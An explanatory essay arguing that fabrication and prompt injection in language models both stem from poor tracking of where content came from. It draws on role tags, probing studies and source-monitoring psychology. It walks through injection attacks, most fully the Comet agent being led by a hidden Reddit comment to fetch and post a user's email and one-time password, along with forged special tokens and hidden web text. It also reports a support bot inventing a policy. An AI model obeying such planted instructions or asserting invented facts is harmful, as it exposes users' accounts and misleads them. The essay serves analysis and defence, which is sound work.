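# Source tracking as a common root of fabricated facts and hijacked instructions

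## The claim, and how text reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots, search assistants and software agents run on such models, and researchers have studied two of their failures extensively. One is fabrication, a kind of "hallucination" in which the model confidently states something that neither its training nor the documents it was given support. The other is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants a command in text the model was only meant to read, and the model carries it out.

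The best-known example of an invented fact dates from November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a traveller could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. The reply linked to a webpage that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

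Researchers who study language models retell this case, but it is poor evidence about how such models behave. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of program the chatbot was. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* reports that a spokesperson said the company built it before generative AI became available. The law firm McMillan, in *A Word of Caution*, raises the possibility that the chatbot used an outdated script, which would make the error a stale fact rather than a fabrication. A safer example comes from Cursor, a coding assistant. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that in April 2025 customers asked why the program kept logging them out, and an AI support bot signing itself "Sam" blamed a new login policy. The policy, worded in eWeek's report as "one device per subscription as a core security feature", did not exist.

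The second failure, hijacked instructions, looks different. Comet, a web browser from Perplexity, has a built-in agent that can click, type and open pages for its user. In *Agentic Browser Security*, published in August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated an attack on it. They hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When a user clicked the button to summarize the page, Comet opened the user's Perplexity account, copied the email address, requested a one-time password, fetched it from the user's Gmail and posted both the address and the password as a reply to the comment. Real attackers have since tried similar things. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

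The thesis is that fabricated facts and hijacked instructions both arise because language models keep poor track of where content came from. Cursor's bot presented a sentence as company policy when it came from no policy. Comet treated a stranger's comment as a request from its user. The weak version of the thesis is only that the two failures resemble each other. The middle version is that better source tracking (marking, representing, using and reporting where content came from) would reduce both. The strong version is that one internal mechanism produces both. Evidence for a weaker version does not automatically support a stronger one, because two faults can look alike but have separate causes, and one remedy can help with two unrelated faults.

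### Tokens, weights and context

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. Given the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow:

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. *Agentic AI and Security*, an article on Martin Fowler's software site, describes a chat as a single growing document to which the user and the model take turns adding text.

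Apart from the element of chance in picking a token, the formula has two inputs, the weights and the context. The weights hold the knowledge the model stored in training. The context, tokens t₁ to tₙ, holds everything else, including the model's own past. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that rewriting a model's previous reply in the context in effect gives it a new memory, because the model has no other record of that reply.

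### One conversation in two forms

OpenAI (2025) published the format in which its openly released gpt-oss models receive a conversation. In the worked example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the model looks it up with a tool, an outside program it can call. An ordinary chat service would show the user only the question and the answer. The model receives much more text, all in one unbroken sequence. The table shows this sequence from top to bottom, with plain words in place of the special marks.

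| Role tag | What follows the tag | Writer | On the user's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model's identity, the date, how much reasoning to do | The system's software | No |
| Developer | An instruction to be friendly; a list of weather tools | The company running the service | No |
| User | The question about San Francisco | The user | Yes |
| Assistant (reasoning) | A note to call the weather tool | The model | No |
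| Assistant (tool call) | The name of the city, in machine-readable form | The model | No |
| Tool | Sunny, temperature 20 | The weather program | No |
| Assistant (reply) | The answer, which the model now writes | The model | Yes |

The role tags in the left-hand column are the only explicit sign of who wrote what. Each tag consists of special tokens that the chat software inserts around a stretch of text, and each role carries a different authority. OpenAI ranks system text highest and tool output lowest. This order is known as the instruction hierarchy, and developers try to teach it to their models in training. In OpenAI's format, reasoning is a separate channel within the assistant role; other systems give it a role of its own. The software also controls how much of the model's earlier work stays in the sequence. OpenAI tells developers to delete old reasoning once the model has given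 its final answer, but to keep it while a tool call is under way.

This arrangement began as a prompting habit and was not designed as a security system. Ye and colleagues recount that around 2020, people who wanted an answer from a model typed the words "User" and "Assistant" into their prompts, because its training data contained dialogues in that form. ChatGPT replaced the typed words with tags that software inserts and users cannot change. Developers later added roles for tool output and reasoning as the need arose.

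The tokenizer normally prevents outsiders from typing a working role tag. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays an explanation from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini, the marker that opens the assistant's turn is a single reserved token, number 32001. When the same characters appear in a user's message or on a web page, the software should encode them as six ordinary tokens, which do not function as the marker. Willison adds that many implementations fail to do this, which lets an attacker forge the tag. Where the software encodes the text correctly, an attacker can only imitate the way a role sounds. Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for cases where a model mistakes that imitation for the real role.

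### What retrieval adds

A model's stored knowledge ends where its training ended, and it never included a company's private files. Retrieval fills this gap by using software to search for relevant documents and add their text to the context, where the model can draw on it. OpenAI's browser tool, for instance, lets the model search the web, open a result and look for a phrase within it. The results enter the sequence as tool output. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) note in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* that retrieval supplies the evidence but does not ensure that the model uses it.

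Strangers can also write into the context. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions to AI assistants, five of them hidden from human readers. Programs that extract text from web pages ignore styling, so they treat white letters on a white background like any other text. Two of the six instructions were lost on the way, and the other four reached the model as ordinary page text. The model received the £52 subscription price that human readers saw and, a few lines below it, a request to tell the user that the subscription was free.

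Planted text like this need not look like an attack. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave the AI assistants Claude and Codex an algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. One version of the file contained a sixth problem, invisible on the printed page. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but still solved the hidden problem.

These cases also show that role tags are coarse. A tool tag can mark a whole web page as outside material, but it does not separate the council's prices from the planted line within the page, or a Reddit post from the comment beneath it. Comet may not have marked the page at all. Chaikin and Sahib write that it passed page text to its model "without distinguishing between the user's instructions and untrusted content". If the software did not mark the source, the demonstration does not show how well the model would have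 used such a mark.

Text in the context can still carry some kind of label, but a fact that the model recalls from its weights has none. According to earlier research that Boer and colleagues summarise, no single weight holds a fact; recall emerges from patterns spread across the network and varies with the wording of the question. Recall therefore seems to include no record of which document a fact came from, or whether it came from one at all. A well-remembered date and a plausible guess both appear as likely next tokens. Under the thesis, then, source tracking involves two different tasks, since the model has to heed labels that others attach to supplied text but would have to produce its own labels for stored knowledge. This is an inference from how models store facts, not a measurement, and recalling and guessing may still look different inside the model.

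### The older diagnosis

Security researchers had an explanation for prompt injection well before anyone looked inside a model for its cause. Bruce Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), an essay on his blog, compares it to a telephone fraud of the 1960s. Anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call for free, and a toy whistle from a cereal box produced that tone. AT&T could change its tones or try to keep them secret, but the fraud remained possible because commands to the switch travelled along the same line as voices. In the 1980s, a new standard fixed the problem by moving the commands to a separate channel. Schneier argues that language models have the same flaw because data and commands reach them mixed together, but that engineers cannot simply separate the two, since a model is useful precisely because what it reads changes what it does.

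David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is more pessimistic in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker slips database commands into a form field, and programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token, so on this view prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, from January 2026, that nobody knows whether a model that takes trusted and untrusted text through one channel can be immune.

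The shared channel surely explains part of why injections work, but role tags complicate that explanation. Software can mark the source of each stretch of text with tokens that, if properly reserved, outsiders cannot produce, even though the tokens travel in the same channel as the text. If injections succeed even when every stretch is tagged correctly, the channel alone does not explain them, and we also need to know how the model uses the tags. The source-tracking thesis starts from this point and places the fault in the model as well as in how text reaches it.

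The thesis also covers a case that the telephone comparison does not. Cursor's bot invented a policy without any attacker, and a perfect separation of commands from data would not have prevented this, because the policy did not have to come from anyone's text. To cover that case, the thesis has to treat the model's weights as another source that the model can lose track of. This is its boldest step and probably the least obvious to most readers.

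### Reading a model's activations

A claim about what happens inside a model calls for some way of looking inside. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads some property off them. To build one, researchers run the model on many examples whose property they know, say answers recalled from memory and answers copied from a passage, and record the activations h. They then fit a formula such as

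p = σ(w·h + b)

where w and b are numbers learned from the examples and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model itself stays as it was. If the probe also sorts new examples correctly, the activations contain information that goes along with the property, in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to pick up.

That information may not be what the researchers were looking for. In ordinary chats, text under the user tag also has a user's style, with many questions and requests, so a probe trained on chats could learn the style and ignore the tag. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye et al., 2026) avoids this by wrapping identical snippets of web text in each of five role tags, so that only the tag differs. Boer and colleagues checked for a similar leak by training classifiers on the words alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives roughly 0.5, these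 classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.68 and the probes scored as much as 0.96, which suggests that wording explains part of the probes' performance but not most of it.

A probe can find a trace of a text's source in the activations even if the later layers don't use it. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to alter the text or the activations and see whether the output changes. A failed probe also proves little, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

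## What it takes to keep track of a source

When a user pastes an email from a stranger into a chat, either person could count as its source, because the user put it there and the stranger wrote it. The word "source" covers at least four properties of a text, and a model may get one right and another wrong.

The channel is how the text entered the context, whether the user typed it, a tool returned it, or the model wrote it. The author is whoever wrote the words. Authority is how far the text may direct what the model does. Reliability is how good the text is as evidence.

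Role tags record which channel a piece of text came through, and the instruction hierarchy gives each channel a default level of authority. Neither shows how reliable the text is. A user who gets today's date wrong still has more authority than the calendar program that returns the right date. A chemistry paper fetched by a search tool may be excellent evidence about a reaction, but it has no authority to make the model send an email.

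### Three hard cases

| Case | Channel | Author | Authority | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a stranger's email | The user's message | The stranger | None for requests in the email | Depends on the stranger |
| A web page quotes the user | Tool output | The user, if the quotation is genuine | None | Depends on the page |
| The user says "follow the steps in this file" | Tool output or attachment | Whoever wrote the file | Borrowed from the user, within limits | Depends on the file |

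A model that followed the role tags perfectly could still mishandle the pasted email. The stranger's words sit under the user tag, so if the email ends with a request to forward last month's invoices, the model would treat that request as the user's. To avoid this, it has to distinguish the user's words from the stranger's within the message, where no tag separates them.

Knowing the author is not enough either. Suppose the web page is a forum thread in which the user once wrote "please delete my account" to a moderator. The user is not asking the model for anything now. The page's owner could also have made up the quotation.

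With the file, the user gives authority to text that someone else wrote. The model may then run a command from an installation guide, but uploading the user's passwords would go beyond anything the user plausibly meant. No tag can mark that limit, because it depends on what the user wanted. Howard's algebra quiz is a mild example. Two AI assistants solved a problem in it that human readers could not see. The user had asked for worked answers, so solving the hidden problem arguably fell within the request.

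These distinctions create a difficulty for the thesis. Prompt injection is mainly a mistake about authority, while fabrication is mainly a mistake about reliability, or about whether any memory or document supplied the claim at all. If "source" meant authority for one failure and reliability for the other, the two failures would have little in common.

The thesis therefore holds only if channel and author matter for both fabricated facts and hijacked instructions. A model has the information it needs to ignore a command if it registers that the command is part of a stranger's comment, and to hedge a claim if it registers that the claim is its own guess. It must still work out how much authority or trust to give the sentence, and it could get that wrong even if its source tracking were perfect.

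### Four stages at which tracking can fail

Source tracking can fail before the model runs if the input does not mark where the text came from. Comet's makers may have left out such a mark when they passed page text to their model. A model can still infer the source from the style of the text, but an attacker controls the style. Early marking seems to help people too. *Binding an Event to Its Source at Encoding Improves Children's source monitoring* (2017) reports this benefit in children and also explains why a lost source matters later. Someone who learns that a website was wrong cannot discard what it taught them unless they remember which facts came from it.

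Even when a tag marks the source of a text, the model may not represent that source. The tag may be thousands of tokens back, and by the time the model processes a sentence deep inside a web page, its activations may no longer distinguish that sentence from the user's words. Researchers usually test for this with probes.

A model may also represent the source of a text without using that information. Its activations would then distinguish a tool's output from a user's request, but it would respond to both in the same way. Some experiments suggest this happens with injected commands.

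Finally, the model may be unable to report the source when asked. A report is not always good evidence of where the answer came from, because the model could answer from memory, then find the same answer in the document and name the document as its source. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) tested for this by letting a model answer normally, altering selected entries in its cache (the intermediate results it keeps for text it has already processed), and only then asking where the answer had come from. The altered entries affected the report, so the model was drawing at least partly on a trace left from answering, not just rereading the document. Intervening on this trace could also change which source supplied the answer.

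A reader who sees only the finished answer may be unable to tell whether it came from a document or from the model's memory. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that when the two agree, both produce equally plausible text. It proposes running the model with and without the document and comparing the internal representations.

The stage at which source tracking fails matters because different stages need different remedies. Better tags can supply missing marks, but they do little for a model that already registers the tag and ignores it. The two failures may also tend to occur at different stages. When an injection succeeds despite correct tags, the model must have failed to represent the source, use it, or work out its authority. A fact recalled from the weights seems never to have had a mark. One remedy might still help with both failures, but this difference makes a single shared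 mechanism less likely.

### The thesis as premises

Stated in full, the argument has seven parts:

1. A model receives text from every source as one sequence, and its weights hold facts without a record of their origin.
2. To state facts responsibly and obey the right people, a model has to treat content differently depending on where it came from.
3. Where marks are missing or have little effect, models infer the source from cues such as style and plausibility, which can mislead them.
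4. Many fabrications occur because a model treats its own guess as something it recalled or read.
5. Many injections succeed because a model treats a third party's text as if it came from someone with authority.
6. Better source tracking would reduce both failures.
7. One internal mechanism produces both failures.

The weak version needs only premises 1 to 5. The middle version adds premise 6, and the strong version adds premise 7. Premise 6 could hold without premise 7 if training taught a model two separate skills that both depend on knowing the source.

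The weak version would be wrong if either fabricated facts or hijacked instructions had little to do with source tracking. If most false statements came from errors that models had learned faithfully from their training data, the fault would lie in the data, since the models would be recalling it correctly. And if models usually recognized an injected command as a stranger's but carried it out because it looked helpful, they would be misjudging a source they had tracked correctly.

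Testing the middle version requires an intervention that measurably improves source tracking. If the intervention reduced only successful injections or only fabrication, that would count against premise 6. A reduction in both would not be enough to confirm the premise, because a model that refuses most requests also invents fewer facts and obeys fewer attackers, yet it may be no better at telling sources apart.

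If the strong version is right, altering the activations that distinguish a user's words from a web page's should change both the model's tendency to fabricate and its tendency to obey injections. If each failure responded to changes in a different set of activations, that would be strong evidence against a single mechanism. A correlation across models, with the better ones fabricating less and resisting more attacks, would be weak evidence for a single mechanism, since better models improve at many unrelated things.

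The thesis becomes impossible to refute if every case where a model registers a source correctly and misbehaves anyway is counted as a failure to use the source. Its defenders should use that description only when the source information could have changed the model's behavior, because otherwise it is uninformative. If strengthening the model's internal representation of "this is tool output" doesn't change how often it follows instructions in that output, the cause is probably something else, such as how training rewarded it for following instructions.

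### How people tell where a memory came from

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people. In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the term "reality monitoring" for how people distinguish memories of what they perceived from memories of what they imagined. In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay extended the idea to all judgments about where a memory came from. Their framework covers mistaken eyewitnesses, people who mistake someone else's idea for their own, and people who absorb fiction as fact.

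Its central claim is that people have to infer where a memory came from, because memories do not come labelled with their source. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia article also titled *Source Monitoring*, explain that people make this inference from the memory's qualities. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds, places and times, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. These are only tendencies, and the memory of a vivid dream can contain more detail than the memory of a dull afternoon. Correct and mistaken judgments come from the same process, so on this account a false memory does not require a special fault.

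Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, give the example of someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it, and so attributes it to the radio. In their account, people might make such a judgment by weighing the features of the memory together, similar to how a probe weighs activations, or by comparing the memory with earlier ones whose source they know.

Most of these judgments are quick, but people can also check them. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone clearly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. People make this slower check more often when a mistake would have serious consequences.

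One familiar error is to remember an inference as something heard. In the column *Reality Monitoring*, Johnson describes an experiment in which people heard about a spy who threw a secret document into the fireplace just in time. Many later thought they had heard that the spy burned it. That wasn't in the story, and the fire may not even have been lit. The listeners had filled a gap with a plausible detail and then forgotten that they had supplied it, which is close to the proposal about models in premise 4.

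Plausibility also guides people when they name a source directly. According to *Source memory for advertisements*, someone may decide that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. This guess works as long as newspapers print what readers expect of them. The sound of a voice can mislead people in the same way. Garrison and colleagues cite a study in which people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. Participants more often claimed to have heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice. If premise 3 is right, a command on a web page written to sound like a user exploits something similar in a model.

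The test of language models described below follows nearly the same design as Garrison and colleagues' own experiment. Forty-five young adults saw or heard familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Sometimes the second word was missing and they had to complete the pair. Later they were given the first word and said whether they had perceived the second, imagined it, or never encountered the pair.

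People remembered word pairs better when they had made up the second word themselves, recognising 89.8% of those pairs compared with 82.8% of the pairs they had been given whole. Even so, they more often mistook an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse. One explanation in the literature is that people expect to remember thinking something up, so when they don't remember the effort, they conclude that the word came from outside.

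### How far the comparison with models goes

Human memory is a fairly good comparison for the knowledge in a model's weights. According to *The effect of disagreement on children’s source memory performance*, people also seem to acquire most of their beliefs without a record of where they came from, and to work out the source afterwards. In both cases, a plausible completion can pass for a memory because nothing attached to it shows that it isn't one.

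Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, applied the clinical term "source amnesia" to models. They asked LLaMA-2, an early open model with 7 billion weights, to describe detritivores (animals that feed on dead matter) and then to cite a source for the description. It cited and summarised a paper that does not exist. But a person with source amnesia learned the fact somewhere and has forgotten where. LLaMA-2's description may have drawn on thousands of documents, so there may have been no single source to forget. The invented citation shows that the model could not report a source, but not whether it had forgotten one. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, suggests only "certain interpretive similarities" between some model errors and human source misattribution.

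The comparison with human memory is much weaker for text in the context. A person recalling a past event cannot reread it, and has to infer the source because the memory has no label. A model can attend to the exact words of an earlier turn for as long as the software keeps them in the context, and those words may carry a tag naming their role. If the model infers the source of tagged text from its style, it is failing to use a label it has. The human framework makes this mistake easy to describe but does not explain it.

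Research on human source monitoring also doesn't directly cover obedience. Someone who forgets whether a story came from a tabloid or a news magazine may believe it too readily, but won't usually take orders from it. The framework therefore fits fabrication better than injection, and the thesis needs a separate explanation of why a model that misjudges who is speaking would do what the speaker asks.

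### Testing models on their own words

A model's own earlier output can connect the two failures. If a model cannot tell its words from the user's, it can later treat something it invented as something the user said, or even approved. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard tested six open models on this distinction in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), using word pairs from earlier research on people.

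Four of the models were versions of Gemma 3, two with 12 billion weights and two with 27 billion. Gemma's developers had trained one model of each size to run at lower numerical precision. The other two were Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, and Llama 4, a larger model divided into "expert" networks, only some of which run on each token.

On half the trials, the prompt gave both words of a pair and the model had to copy the second. On the other half, the prompt gave one word and a blank, which the model had to fill with a new word. The model also rated how closely the two words were related. It then labelled the second word "external" if the prompt had supplied it or "internal" if the model had generated it, and rated its confidence in the label from 1 to 6.

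#### Judging the source at once

In the first experiment, the models judged each word soon after writing it, either within the same reply or in a series of four turns. Over 3,456 trials, all six models identified their own words perfectly. The test was easy because the blank and the model's answer were both near in the context.

Models had more trouble with supplied words. Llama 3.3 labelled 94.4% of them correctly in a single reply and 100% over four turns, but the smaller ordinary Gemma labelled only 47.9% correctly over four turns, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

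Much of the difference came from misreading, where a model wrote a different word instead of copying the one supplied. Ranjan and colleagues call this a "reading hallucination", and it was the strongest predictor of a wrong source judgment. With other factors held constant, the odds of a correct judgment were about 46 times lower when it occurred. Some of these judgments were arguably not wrong. If the prompt supplied "needle" and the model wrote "cotton", then "cotton" was the model's own word, and "internal" describes it fairly.

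The researchers' statistical analysis predicted that a model would name the source correctly at least 90.9% of the time when it had copied the word correctly, excluding one model for which they had no reliable estimate. The results for the smaller ordinary Gemma are a reason to treat this prediction with care. Splitting the task over four turns reduced its misreadings from 63.2% to 10.4%, but the share of correctly copied words that it attributed to the prompt, their true source, fell from 100% to 53.5%.

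#### Judging the source later

The second experiment separated the two tasks. A model first worked through 10 or 20 pairs and then answered a source question about each. The question showed only the first word of the pair, so the model had to connect that word to the earlier turn. The 4,800 runs produced 72,000 judgments. In half the runs, the model learned after each answer whether it had been right.

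| Condition | Supplied words correct | Self-generated words correct | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| All runs | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% |

The 38.5% score on self-generated words is below the 50% expected from guessing because the models tended to answer "external". The larger low-precision Gemma did this to an extreme degree, getting every one of its own words wrong in 376 of its 400 runs without feedback. Averaging the scores for self-generated and external words largely cancels out this tendency and gives about 57%, with or without feedback.

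Ranjan and colleagues also used a standard measure that separates ability from bias:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of self-generated words that the model labels internal, and F is the share of supplied words that it labels internal. The score is z(H) − z(F), where z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of word scores about 0, however strongly it favours one label. A model with H at 84% and F at 16% scores about 2.

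Without feedback, most of the models scored close to 0. The clear exception was Llama 3.3, which scored 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. Ranjan and colleagues interpret the higher accuracy on supplied words as matching the human framework, in which perceived items leave richer traces. That interpretation is doubtful for most of the models. Their scores near 0 show that they hardly distinguished the two kinds of word, and a preference for answering "external" is enough to explain the difference in accuracy. Llama 3.3's result is more informative because it shows that at least one model of this generation could do the task.

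#### What feedback changed

Feedback moved the models' answers away from "external" without making them more accurate overall. The models reacted very differently. Llama 3.3 improved to 2.28 after 10 pairs, but it now tended to be more confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers. Its confidence scored 0.34 on a scale where 0.5 means that confidence has no relation to being right.

The smaller ordinary Gemma fell to −0.95 after 10 pairs, systematically giving the opposite of the right answer. A model with no information about the source should score around 0. The low score suggests that Gemma had some information about the source but attached the wrong label to it, unless it was responding to a pattern in the feedback rather than to the words. If it was mislabeling the source, then it did represent the source and failed at a later step.

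Feedback also made the models copy less accurately, multiplying the odds of a misreading by 3.7 in the shorter runs and by more in the longer ones. But misreading no longer explained most of the source errors. Without feedback, the models correctly judged the source of 79.1% of the supplied words they had copied accurately and 67.9% of those they had misread. With feedback, they did slightly worse on the accurately copied words (53.4%) than on the misread ones (58.8%). Over the whole experiment, confidence did not reliably rise or fall with correctness, so it did not help in spotting errors.

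#### What the delay measured

The earlier turns stayed in the conversation, so each original prompt, with its supplied word or its blank, should still have been in the context when the models were questioned. They needed only to find the right turn and check whether it contained a blank, not to remember it as a person would. If the prompts were still in the context, the errors arose in the later stages of tracking, because the input marked the source and the models failed to use the mark.

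The researchers left the maximum context length at the software's default, which could weaken that conclusion. If the default was too short for some runs, the earliest pairs would have dropped out and the models would have had to guess. Lost pairs seem unlikely to explain everything, since most models were already near 0 after only 10 pairs.

The task was also artificial, because a single word carries little of the style that distinguishes a user's request from a model's reply. Ranjan and colleagues did not test web pages, retrieved documents or tool output. All six models came from two families and were far smaller than the strongest systems of late 2026. The experiments measured only behaviour, so they cannot show where inside a model the distinction was lost.

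Closely related words also affected the models differently from people. In people, such words encourage false memories, because a related word comes to mind easily and later feels like something they heard. In the models, related pairs slightly reduced misreading in the first experiment and had almost no effect on source accuracy in the second. Models and people can therefore make similar-looking source errors for different reasons.

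## Answering from memory or from supplied text

In the word-pair experiments, models had to separate their own words from a user's. They face a similar problem with facts whenever a question comes with a document, because they can answer from the document or from their weights. Researchers call a disagreement between the two a knowledge conflict.

A model can err by relying too much on either its memory or a supplied document. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in March 2019 and changed it back in September 2022. Suppose a model's training ended in 2021, so it recalls Nur-Sultan, and a user supplies a news report from October 2022 and asks for the capital. If the model still answers "Nur-Sultan", it has ignored a correct document. A newer model that recalls Astana would make the opposite mistake if it answered "Nur-Sultan" because a user supplied a travel guide from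 2020.

A model that always relies on the document, or always on its memory, will get at least one of the two questions wrong. To get both right, it needs to consider how old the document is and roughly when its own training ended, which are facts about its sources rather than about Kazakhstan.

### Being faithful and being right

The right answer also depends on the task. If the user wants a summary of the 2020 guide, the summary should give the capital as Nur-Sultan because the guide does. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a student's essay that describes Confucius as an American philosopher of the Civil War period. If a model's summary calls him Chinese, it misreports the essay, and a teacher who relies on the summary will miss the student's mistake.

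Whether a model should answer from memory or from supplied text can change within a conversation. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) gives the example of a user who pastes in a newspaper opinion piece and asks for its main argument. The model should stick to the article. When the user then asks for criticisms of the argument, the model should draw on its own knowledge, since the article may present doubtful claims as settled.

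In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze object that earlier experiments on knowledge conflicts mostly used questions about a passage, and so assumed that the model should always follow the passage. In such a test, a model that answers from memory counts as unfaithful, even if its answer is true.

Faithfulness to the supplied text and accuracy conflict only when the answer has to be a single claim with no source attached. A model can satisfy both by writing, "The guide gives the capital as Nur-Sultan, but the city is now called Astana again." To do so, it has to track which name came from the guide and which came from memory.

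### Which source models follow

*How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025) summarizes earlier research, which found that models tend to keep to memories they hold with high confidence and defer to the supplied text on less familiar facts. To find the origin of this tendency, the study trained models on text with controlled properties. The models learned to use both sources well only when the training text had three features that developers usually consider harmful: documents that repeated themselves, documents that were moderately inconsistent, and facts that appeared with very unequal frequency. A plausible explanation is that a model would not learn that text can be wrong from perfectly consistent documents, or learn to trust some memories more than others if every fact appeared equally often.

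*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that confidence mattered much less. When the prompt contained one supplied source and nothing to bring up the model's competing memory, four of the five models followed the text in 97% to 100% of cases where they had low certainty about the stored fact, and in 94% to 99% where they had high certainty. The quality of the evidence in the text predicted their behaviour better than their certainty did. By that account, a model given the travel guide would probably repeat its outdated name, however firmly it had learned the current one.

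Text can displace a model's memory even without contradicting it. *Three Regimes* gives the example of a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* and is asked again after reading an unrelated passage about medieval poetry. The example draws on experiments by Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*. Across six models and three subject areas, the models disregarded the stored answer more than 60% of the time. Trusting the wrong source cannot explain this, because the passage offered no competing answer. The presence of a document seems to have been enough to make the models look for the answer there.

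### When a document departs from the usual pattern

Models also make the opposite error and replace what a document contains with what such documents usually contain. Li and colleagues measured this on 1,000 Wikipedia texts. They swapped names for similar ones, such as "Bohr" for "Einstein", and asked eight models to summarize, rephrase or answer questions about the texts. They then counted how often the models restored the original name.

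When GPT-4o summarized the texts, it restored the original name in a little over 5% of cases, about twice as often as the smaller GPT-4o mini. Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion weights differed by a similar factor. The position of the name mattered more. GPT-4o restored 11.8% of the names altered in the first quarter of a text, but only 1.0% of those in the last quarter. Wikipedia articles put their most important names first, so the difference could reflect importance as much as position. The models also may not have relied on memory alone, since a passage about relativity contains other clues that "Bohr" is wrong.

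The effect is larger when a whole procedure is unusual. In *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to turn descriptions of business processes into formal diagrams. A normal sales process begins with a customer's inquiry and ends with a confirmation of the order. The researchers reversed the process in one altered version, and in another they kept the structure but shuffled the activities. Every prompt listed the permitted activity names, so the models could make mistakes only in arranging them.

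The researchers then checked whether each diagram resembled the process in the description or the conventional one. Ten models each worked on two altered versions of four processes, making 80 attempts from written descriptions and 80 from event logs, which record the order of steps in individual cases. The models clearly reverted to the conventional process 27 times with descriptions and 20 times with logs. Telling the models to disregard background knowledge reduced these numbers to 13 and 10.

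Doing well on conventional descriptions did little to keep a model accurate on altered ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average similarity to the correct diagram for conventional descriptions, at 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score fell to 0.33 for reversed processes and 0.11 for shuffled ones. The smaller o4-mini scored 0.53, 0.64 and 0.50 on the same three versions. Kourani and colleagues found no direct relationship between a model's size and its fidelity to unusual documents, while Li and colleagues found that larger models corrected more. The difference may come from the tasks. A model can restore a name only if it has learned it, which is more likely for larger models, but even small models have learned that inquiries come before confirmations.

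A process that begins by confirming an order nobody has placed looks like a mistake, and a human analyst might well question it. The models were wrong to redraw it as the usual process without telling anyone.

### Text that holds only part of the answer

A document often contains only part of the information needed to answer a question. Suppose an email mentions that Mina's flight lands in Astana, and the user asks which country's entry rules apply to her. The email gives the city, but the model has to supply the country from memory. Cheng and colleagues call such knowledge complementary and included it in their benchmark, EchoQA. In a summary of the work, they report that models suppress their own knowledge in these cases too, and have trouble combining it with the text.

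The strict instructions that helped in the last two experiments are therefore risky as a general remedy. "Use only the text" stops a model from correcting the student's essay, but it also forbids using the knowledge that Astana is in Kazakhstan. A model that obeyed it should reply that the email does not contain the answer, which is accurate but unhelpful.

Open-ended questions can lead models to add facts from memory to the text they are given. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024), Tao, Hiatt and colleagues gave nine models 2 to 50 simple sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked them to write about its subject "with this information". One prompt had four sentences about the Boeing 717, covering its engines and seating columns. GPT-4o repeated them and added that the aircraft holds up to 117 passengers, which none of the sentences mentioned.

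When the models were given 10 sentences of text, 44% of the sentences in their answers did not follow from it, and with 30 or more the share settled at about a third. Tao and colleagues count all such additions as stored knowledge, but some were false, so the category mixes recall with invention. They found fewer false additions when they supplied more text, but with long inputs the models drew mainly on the first half. A model can therefore still add something from memory while leaving out relevant information from the document.

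If neither the text nor the weights contain the answer, the model should say that it doesn't know, and any other answer it gives is a fabrication.

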